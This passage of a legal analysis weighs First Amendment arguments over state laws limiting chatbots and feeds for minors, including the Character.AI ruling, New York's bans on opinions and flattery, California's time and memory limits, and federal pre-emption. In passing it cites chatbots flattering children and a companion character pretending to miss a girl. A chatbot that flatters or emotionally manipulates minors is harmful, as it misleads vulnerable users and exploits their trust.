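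Each company is challenging the law only as it applies to its own services, so the state can't win just by pointing to other services the law covers. Davila's ruling on SB 976 favours the state but does not bind the judges in these cases. According to The Dispute Index's summary of its complaint, Google makes its First Amendment argument only against the limits on feeds and challenges the autoplay rule only under Section 230. The autoplay rule is easier to defend as regulation of a product feature, because autoplay starts the next video regardless of its content.

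The companies' best new argument concerns parental consent. SB 976, an earlier California law, lets a parent consent to a personalised feed. If a court applied strict scrutiny to AB 1709, the companies could cite that law as a less restrictive alternative. The state could reply that parental consent protects only children whose parents pay attention. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would not have to choose the least restrictive rule.

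### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death produced an early ruling on this question. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot's replies were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined, at that stage, to hold that the replies were speech. The company had compared chatbots to books, films and games, but in her view it had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech.

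Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. She also let product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Her ruling does not bind other judges, and it left open whether the First Amendment covers chatbots.

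The companies make two main arguments. The first is that developers shape a model's replies through training and written rules, much as an editor sets a newspaper's style without writing every article. The second is that readers have rights of their own. If the state forbids a chatbot from answering a girl's question about contraception or a war, she loses information she was seeking, whether or not the chatbot counts as a speaker.

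States can reply that speech requires someone who means to say something. Nobody at the company chose the sentence that a chatbot character sent to a 14-year-old, and the company may not have expected it. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt about platforms that leave decisions about content to AI.

The argument based on readers' rights is the stronger of the two for the companies because it doesn't depend on what a model or its developer intended, but it has limits. A child's interest in getting an answer about contraception does little to support a right to a chatbot character that pretends to miss her. A law can also restrict protected speech if it survives the level of scrutiny that applies.

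States could also use Davila's reasoning about feeds, since a sycophantic chatbot also repeats users' views back to them, in warmer words, because people like to hear them. But his case concerned the order in which users saw other people's posts. A chatbot reply such as "You're right, she never deserved you" has its own meaning, and a child may act on it. His reasoning therefore fits notifications and memory settings better than the words of a reply.

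### New York's limits on opinions and flattery

New York bars chatbots from giving minors personal opinions or flattering them. The state would probably defend these limits as rules about a product that imitates a person. They apply to every subject and do not favour either side of an argument. The state could also argue that a chatbot has no personal opinions, so it misleads a child about the product when it presents one, just as it does when it claims to be human.

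A company would answer that an inspector has to read a reply to know whether it breaks the law. The law would allow "Your essay has 600 words" but might not allow "I think your essay is good", and the two replies differ only in content. The ban on flattery also restricts praise but not criticism, and courts are especially hostile to rules that favour one viewpoint over another.

The company has the better argument on classification if the court treats chatbot output as speech. The state would then have to show that opinions and flattery harm children and that a narrower rule would not protect them. The company could point to California's narrower limit on excessive praise. It could also cite the vagueness rulings on the Design Code, because New York's law does not define flattery.

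*Paxton* offers little support for requiring adults to prove their age before a chatbot can give them an opinion. Texas required age checks to keep minors from material they had no right to see, but minors generally have a right to hear opinions.

Other parts of the law are much more likely to survive a challenge. The First Amendment does not protect a company's misleading commercial claims about its own product, so a ban on chatbots claiming to be human has a good chance of being upheld. A ban on encouraging suicide is content-based, but it serves a compelling interest and restricts little speech of value to a child. A challenge would go first to a federal court in New York, where judges can draw on the Ninth Circuit's rulings but don't have to follow them.

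The same tests give different results for the other ways of protecting children from chatbots.

| Rule for minors | The state's best argument | A company's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit, unless a parent changes it (California) | It applies whatever the child discusses | It also cuts off homework help and news |
| Memory off, unless a parent changes it (California) | It controls a product setting and the use of private data | Limits on using information can also limit speech |
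| No sexual role-play (part of several laws) | *Paxton* lets states keep sexual material from minors | A broad definition would also cover romance or sex education |
| No AI companions at all (GUARD Act, a federal bill) | It targets simulated relationships, not ideas | It defines companions partly by what they express, then bars everything they say to minors |

The GUARD Act would be the hardest to defend in court because it removes the most speech and also requires adults to prove their age. California's time and memory limits are easier to defend because they are mostly content-neutral.

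California's risk assessments could be vulnerable in court, because the Ninth Circuit blocked the Design Code's assessments in 2024. The state can distinguish the two because the Design Code made companies judge what children might see online, including other people's speech, while Adam's Law makes a company test whether its own chatbot encourages self-harm. That resembles ordinary product testing, but the distinction would help the state less if a court decided that the chatbot's replies are the company's speech.

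### Whether federal law could override the states

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which lawyers call pre-emption. Section 230 is one basis for pre-emption, but it fits chatbots less well than social media. It protects services from liability for information that others provide, and a chatbot company's own system writes the replies.

Congress could also pass a law that displaces state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed officials to draft a national law that would pre-empt many of them.

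The order exempted child safety only from the draft law and did not expressly stop the task force from suing over a state's child-safety rules. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 described a narrower exemption, which would let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. The New York and California laws apply specifically to chatbots, so a federal statute with that wording might override them.

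Neither the order nor the recommendations can cancel a state law. Only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can do that. A federal law that limited what chatbots may tell children would have to pass the same First Amendment tests as a state law.
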